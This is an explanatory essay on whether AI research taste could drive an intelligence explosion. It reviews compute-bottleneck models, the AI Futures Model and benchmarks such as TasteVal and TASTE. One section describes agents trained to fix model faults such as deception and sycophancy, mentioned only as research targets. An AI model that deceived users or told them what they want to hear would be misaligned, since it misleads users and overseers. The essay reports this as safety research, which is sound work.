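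Cunningham and colleagues point out that many past algorithmic improvements helped mainly in large models, so the growth of training compute may have made them valuable. In the extreme case they describe, better algorithms stop helping once there is too little training compute to exploit them. A lab with a fixed number of chips would then eventually stop making progress, however good its researchers' ideas were.

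Even without a cap, a bigger workforce might not keep progress accelerating. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of the return to research effort, a ratio that must exceed 1 for AI's improvements to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The central estimates in three fields of AI run from 1.2 to 1.9, but they don't account for compute bottlenecks. If ρ is 0 and labour has half the weight, doubling labour multiplies research output by only about 1.4. Under Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion, the return then falls by half, to between 0.6 and 0.95, and the acceleration would fade unless researchers also got better at using compute.

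### Can taste keep improving itself?

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, treats this as the main way an intelligence explosion could happen without more chips. In the model,

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput.

Throughput combines coding labour with experiment compute. Faster coding raises throughput less and less as the lab runs short of chips, but taste multiplies whatever throughput the lab has. Taste therefore has an even larger effect than in the earlier formula, where it multiplied only the compute.

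Better taste leads to better algorithms, which raise effective compute and so produce models with better taste still. Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and let β measure how quickly ideas get harder to find. With chips and throughput fixed, the pace of progress changes as

pace ∝ S^(m−β),

where S is the total efficiency gain from better algorithms. If m is greater than β, taste improves fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty, and progress accelerates without any other help. Take a tenfold gain in S. If m−β is 0.2, the pace rises to 10^0.2, or about 1.6 times what it was. If m−β is −0.2, the pace falls to about 0.6 times.

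The difference grows over the five OOMs in Aschenbrenner's forecast. Starting at 0.5 OOMs a year, a lab would need about four years to gain them in the first case and about 39 years in the second. So even with self-sustaining taste, a lab wouldn't make a decade's progress in one year unless m exceeded β by more than in the first case or the lab started faster. If other gains had already made the lab four times as fast, the first case would take about a year.

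The group says that only some of the model's values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. With the values chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, taste alone sustains an acceleration in 38% of simulations. After adjusting for factors outside the model, Lifland put the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence at 30% within one year and 60% within three years.

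*On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, a contribution to an online discussion, argues that taste has a lot of room to grow. The very best researchers seem to have perhaps ten times the taste of those at the 90th percentile, though their brains and experience are nearly the same. If such small differences in brains and experience matter that much, people are probably far from the limit, and an AI with a very different design could go much further. The argument may overrate the best researchers' judgement, since luck and access to resources also affect who succeeds. Room to improve also doesn't show that m exceeds β, because taste could have a very high limit and still improve too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

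A reply in the same discussion suggests getting there the way Aschenbrenner proposes, by training models to predict the results of experiments. A model could practise on tens of thousands of experiments, more than any person could.

### Taste that goes stale

Oliver Sourbut, who has written about research automation, doubts that taste can improve so freely. Researchers acquire taste by seeing how experiments turn out, directly or through other people's reports. It also goes out of date as the field moves on to problems where the old intuitions no longer hold. A lab with few chips runs fewer experiments, so its researchers have less experience to help them decide what to try next.

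How much a shortage of experiments slows progress depends on why taste fades. Suppose that progress equals taste times the number of experiments, and that labs learn taste from experiments. If taste fades at a steady rate, because people forget things or leave, then halving the experiments eventually halves taste too, and progress falls to a quarter. If taste fades only because the frontier moves, then with fewer experiments the lab learns less, but its taste also fades more slowly. In this simple model the two effects cancel, and taste depends only on how much the lab learns from each experiment.

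Optimists reply that AI copies can pool what they learn. If advancing the frontier takes 1,000 experiments, a human expert might see ten of them, while an AI could learn from all 1,000. Sourbut agrees that this would help, but points out that people in the same lab already share much of what they find. The gain from pooling also comes only once, because when every copy already learns from every experiment, further improvement has to come from running more experiments or learning more from each one.

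Sourbut also expects steeply diminishing returns from thinking longer about what to try, one of the main ways Aschenbrenner hopes to get around the shortage of compute. If an AI generates proposals whose quality follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 would lie about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million only about 4.9. Sourbut accepts that researchers can do better than this by building on earlier ideas. But the calculation assumes that the AI can recognise the best proposal without testing it, which itself requires taste.

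### Fifteen per cent a point

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the whole feedback loop. They measure AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and ask how much each extra point must add to research productivity for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they put the return to research at 1. Models gain about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The loop therefore sustains itself if each point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

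They then made a rough estimate of the actual gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At 15% a point, their productivity would have risen more than ninefold. They consider even the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, but they also think the gain per point has been rising.

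The 15% threshold is uncertain too. Using the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress the paper cites, 10x a year rather than 3x, would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally rose a hundredfold in six months.

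Better data would have to come from experiments. One proposed experiment would test whether improvements found on small models still work on larger ones, which would help show which of Whitfill and Wu's specifications is right. Only the leading labs have enough compute to do this at full size. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could also randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute each research team gets. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest using AI agents for the labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

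The managers' answers might not reveal much about the cap. According to the CES formula, doubling labour with fixed compute raises the pace by 33% if ρ is −1 and by 41% if ρ is 0. A manager could hardly tell these apart, although the first implies a cap of 2x and the second implies no cap. With 100 times the labour, the predicted speed-up is 2x in the first case and 10x in the second. A lab couldn't hire that many people to test this, but it could give some of its teams 100 times as many agents.

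## How good is AI research taste when it is measured?

The AI Futures Model had to rely on its forecasters' judgement about how quickly research taste improves. In October 2026 Jaffe and Sherburn published TasteVal, which measures experimental taste directly. Other tests from 2026 cover choosing the next step in an investigation, judging research proposals and coming up with new methods. The results differ a lot, partly because the researchers counted different things as a good choice.

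### Eight tasks and a fixed coder

TasteVal separates taste from coding by splitting the work between two roles. The Researcher, the model or person being tested, describes experiments in words and never sees the code. The Coder, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, runs each experiment on a single H100 GPU and reports the results. It isn't told whether a person or a model designed the experiment. The Researcher then decides what the results mean and what to try next. A run ends after 40 GPU-hours or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

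Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they describe a similar, unused task. The Researcher gets about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and has to choose 500 million to train a small model on. The score is the trained model's average error in predicting good-quality text, with each language weighted equally. The pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu, so one question of taste is how often to repeat the Zulu text.

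A good choice therefore improves the score on a hidden test set without using much compute. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid them to read up on the subject before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same Coder and budgets as the models. The best attempt at each task became the expert baseline. Twenty models released between 2023 and 2026 then made six attempts at each task.

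A model's compute multiplier is below 1 if it needs more compute than the expert to reach the same score. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, because the expert matched its final score with about 7% of the budget, or less than three hours.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3 times the expert baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the cost. The baseline is the best result from about three people, while the model's figure is an average of six runs, so the model's lead over a typical expert is probably larger. But the lower end of the interval is close to the baseline, and multipliers often differ between tasks by orders of magnitude. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's figure.

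The leading models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before. At the new rate, a model would reach ten times the baseline, roughly what Aschenbrenner's argument requires, about six months after Opus 5.5. However, the baseline isn't the staff of a leading lab, and the faster trend is based on less than a year of data.

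Final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration. One likely reason is that progress slows towards the end of a run, so a researcher who finishes slightly ahead may have passed the other's final score many hours earlier. The two recent trends imply that each doubling of the multiplier comes with a final score only about 15% better. The multiplier is still the right measure of how much more taste can get from a fixed supply of chips, but its doubling every three months doesn't mean that AI's research results are doubling that fast.

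### Where the models still fall short

Older models often tried one approach and then adjusted its settings for the rest of the run, while newer ones kept finding improvements. Claude Fable 5.1 improved its solution after the thirtieth GPU-hour in 43% of runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5.

The models are worse than the experts at telling a real gain from noise, which is the part of taste Aschenbrenner says least about. In the strongest human runs, people first measured how much the score varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, while people usually made one change at a time, and it seldom abandoned an idea partway through.

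Thinking for longer seems to help somewhat. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It began to write down predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early, and became about 1.4 times as efficient with compute, at 53% greater total cost. That gain equals about six weeks of the recent trend, but the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no gain. This is the closest thing to a direct test of Aschenbrenner's hope that extra thought can replace experiments.

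Every TasteVal task comes with a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two models, which then had to find their own ways to measure progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score visible, so these figures understate how the models would compare with people who couldn't see it either. Still, hiding the score could plausibly halve the multiplier, because Opus 4.5 mostly built its test sets from its own training data, and they often predicted the real score poorly.

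The tasks also need only one GPU, and the Researcher never chooses the problem. TasteVal thus mostly covers fast trial and error against a score, which Lambert already expected AI to do well. It doesn't test whether a model can tell if a line of research is worth starting.

The models also didn't invent much. Jaffe and Sherburn used another model with web access to label 540 final submissions from AI systems. Most of the weaker submissions tuned a known recipe, and most of the stronger ones combined published components. Some modified a component, but none introduced one that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either. Of those, 20% tuned a recipe, 72% combined components and 8% modified one. The result is therefore poor evidence that AI is less inventive than people. With a clear score and 40 GPU-hours, inventing something may be a bad use of the time.

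### Predicting what an experiment will show

Aschenbrenner expects AI to develop such good intuition that labs can skip many experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. They gave each model the task, a description of the experiment and the scores of the preceding experiments, and had it predict the new score. They judged each prediction by how close it was to the actual score.

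Errors here are relative to the typical change in score from one experiment to the next in the same run. Predicting no change from the last score gives an average error of 0.61, and random variation in training and scoring keeps any prediction's average error above about 0.21. The models have closed half of the gap between those two figures, which puts their error at around 0.4. A model with that error can often predict whether a big change will help or hurt, but it will struggle with small changes, and small gains make up much of the labs' ordinary progress.

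The test doesn't show whether this intuition is superhuman, because no people made predictions for comparison. Progress has been gradual, and on the current trend models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030, well after Aschenbrenner's date for superintelligence. However, Jaffe and Sherburn only prompted general-purpose models. Aschenbrenner proposes training AI on the outcomes of millions of experiments, which could produce much faster gains.

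### Picking the next step

Anthropic tested Claude's research judgement on real sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each of 129 sessions, it found a moment where the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

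Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview won 64%. This test comes closer to measuring direction-setting than TasteVal does, because researchers had to decide which line of investigation to follow, though usually only for the next few hours.

But Anthropic had picked moments where it already knew the human choice was poor, so a model could win many of these comparisons with an ordinary suggestion that happened to avoid the detour. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong move, the models won only about 20% of the comparisons. If every moment were either a detour or a strong move, more than about two thirds of the moments would have to be detours for Mythos Preview to win most comparisons overall. Researchers at a leading lab presumably take detours less often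 than that.

The improvement from 51% to 64%, about 17 extra wins in five months, is more informative than either figure alone because both models were tested on the same set of moments. The judge knew where the researcher's choice had led but had to imagine where the model's would have led, because nobody had tried it.

### Judging proposals

Choosing between research proposals is even closer to setting a research direction, and AI has done badly at it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models can pick the AI safety proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, based on questions that might have motivated real proposals. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

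TASTE counts a choice as good if it matches an expert's preference. Its 92 pairs of proposals are ones where a researcher felt strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and every other model scored within the range expected from guessing.

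Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at predicting which proposals experts would prefer, although both were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points either way, and Baig and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to tell which models are better.

Part of the failure may have little to do with taste. Baig and colleagues told the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models often did. Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Across the models, removing the question raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

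The human figure of 77% also overstates how well people do. Before the discussions, and with all levels of confidence included, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues report that agreement rose clearly above chance only for judgements that researchers had discussed and felt strongly confident about. So the 77% applies to the pairs that people found easiest to judge, after discussing the proposals with a colleague, while the models had to judge alone.

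### Proposing methods and testing them

AI looks much stronger when it can test its ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten known faults of language models to fix, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried each one on a small model, training it for about half an hour on one GPU. A method counted as good if it moved the model closer to a perfect score on several safety benchmarks without noticeably harming its general abilities.

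For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, all of whom had published on at least one of the faults. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do this.

The comparison was uneven, and Chen and colleagues treat it that way. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 methods for each fault, while people supplied about four ideas per fault. When scores are noisy, the best of 150 will look better than it is, though the winning methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

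A search like this can succeed without much taste. Trying 150 methods takes only about 75 GPU-hours, so the agents could test many poor ideas. A lab can't search that way when each test needs a large training run. TasteVal is a better guide to that situation because it penalises a researcher for every GPU-hour spent on a bad idea.

Chen and colleagues also tested direction-setting more directly. They started 30 runs from a human expert's idea and let the agents choose their own starting point in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so these agents gained nothing from an expert's opening suggestion within a well-defined problem. However, people had still chosen the faults and the benchmarks, and those choices set most of the direction.

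### Expert agreement or results?

For experimental taste, results are clearly a better standard than agreement with experts. TASTE would mark down a model with better judgement than the experts whenever it disagreed with them, even if it was right, and could give a high score to a model that merely copied their habits. TasteVal gives full credit to an unusual choice that works.

Chen and colleagues also give a reason to doubt expert opinion about untested ideas. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. The scoring was strict, since a method got zero unless it improved every benchmark. But the researchers knew the subject well, had hours to think, and presumably submitted ideas they expected to work.

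Results are a limited test of research taste because researchers can measure them only where success is quick and well defined. Those are also the conditions where AI can learn fastest and a lab needs taste least. Choices of research direction rarely have such quick, clear results. A benchmark can also reward the wrong thing, which a thoughtful expert might notice before anyone runs the experiment.

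Expert preferences therefore remain a useful, though weak, standard for direction-setting. Researchers could improve on it by carrying out both proposals in some of TASTE's pairs and checking whether the experts had picked the more useful one. If they hadn't, a low score on TASTE would matter much less. Until someone does this, TASTE is better evidence that models can't predict what experts will like than that the models have poor taste.

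### From 51% to 88%

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their measurement into the AI Futures Model, where taste alone can sustain an acceleration if it improves faster than ideas become harder to find. They used Daniel Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings, in which taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On TasteVal, it has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025. Using the TasteVal figure instead raises the share of simulations in which taste alone sustains an acceleration from 51% to 88%, and moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

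They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. The confidence interval for the 4.6 estimate is 3.1 to 8.8, so the data don't rule out Kokotajlo's original setting. The calculation assumes that the recent trend continues, and that taste improves as fast in a frontier lab as on tasks that need one GPU. Progress so far has come from tuning and combining known methods, so it could slow if further gains require new ideas.

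Jaffe and Sherburn also added taste to the feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues had estimated without it. A doubling every 4.6 points means that each point makes experiment compute about 16% more productive. In a lab where AI directs every experiment and no money goes to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to researcher quality. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Full automation doesn't seem to have arrived. In an Epoch AI report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it can't, based on early evidence from a benchmark called InnovationEval.

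The most doubtful assumption is that direction-setting improves as fast as experimental taste. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that if it improves more slowly, their results are upper bounds. Anthropic's test of next steps gives some support for steady improvement, at least over short stretches of work. TASTE gives less support. Only Fable 5 judged proposals better than chance, and only narrowly, though the benchmark is so small that it could miss a modest gain.

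Suppose overall taste is the geometric average of experimental taste and direction-setting, weighted equally, and experimental taste keeps doubling every 4.6 points. If direction-setting doesn't improve at all, overall taste doubles only every 9.2 points. That is slower than Kokotajlo assumed, so the chance of a taste-only acceleration would fall below 51% instead of rising to 88%. If direction-setting improves half as fast as experimental taste, overall taste doubles about every 6 points, and the chance would still rise above 51%.
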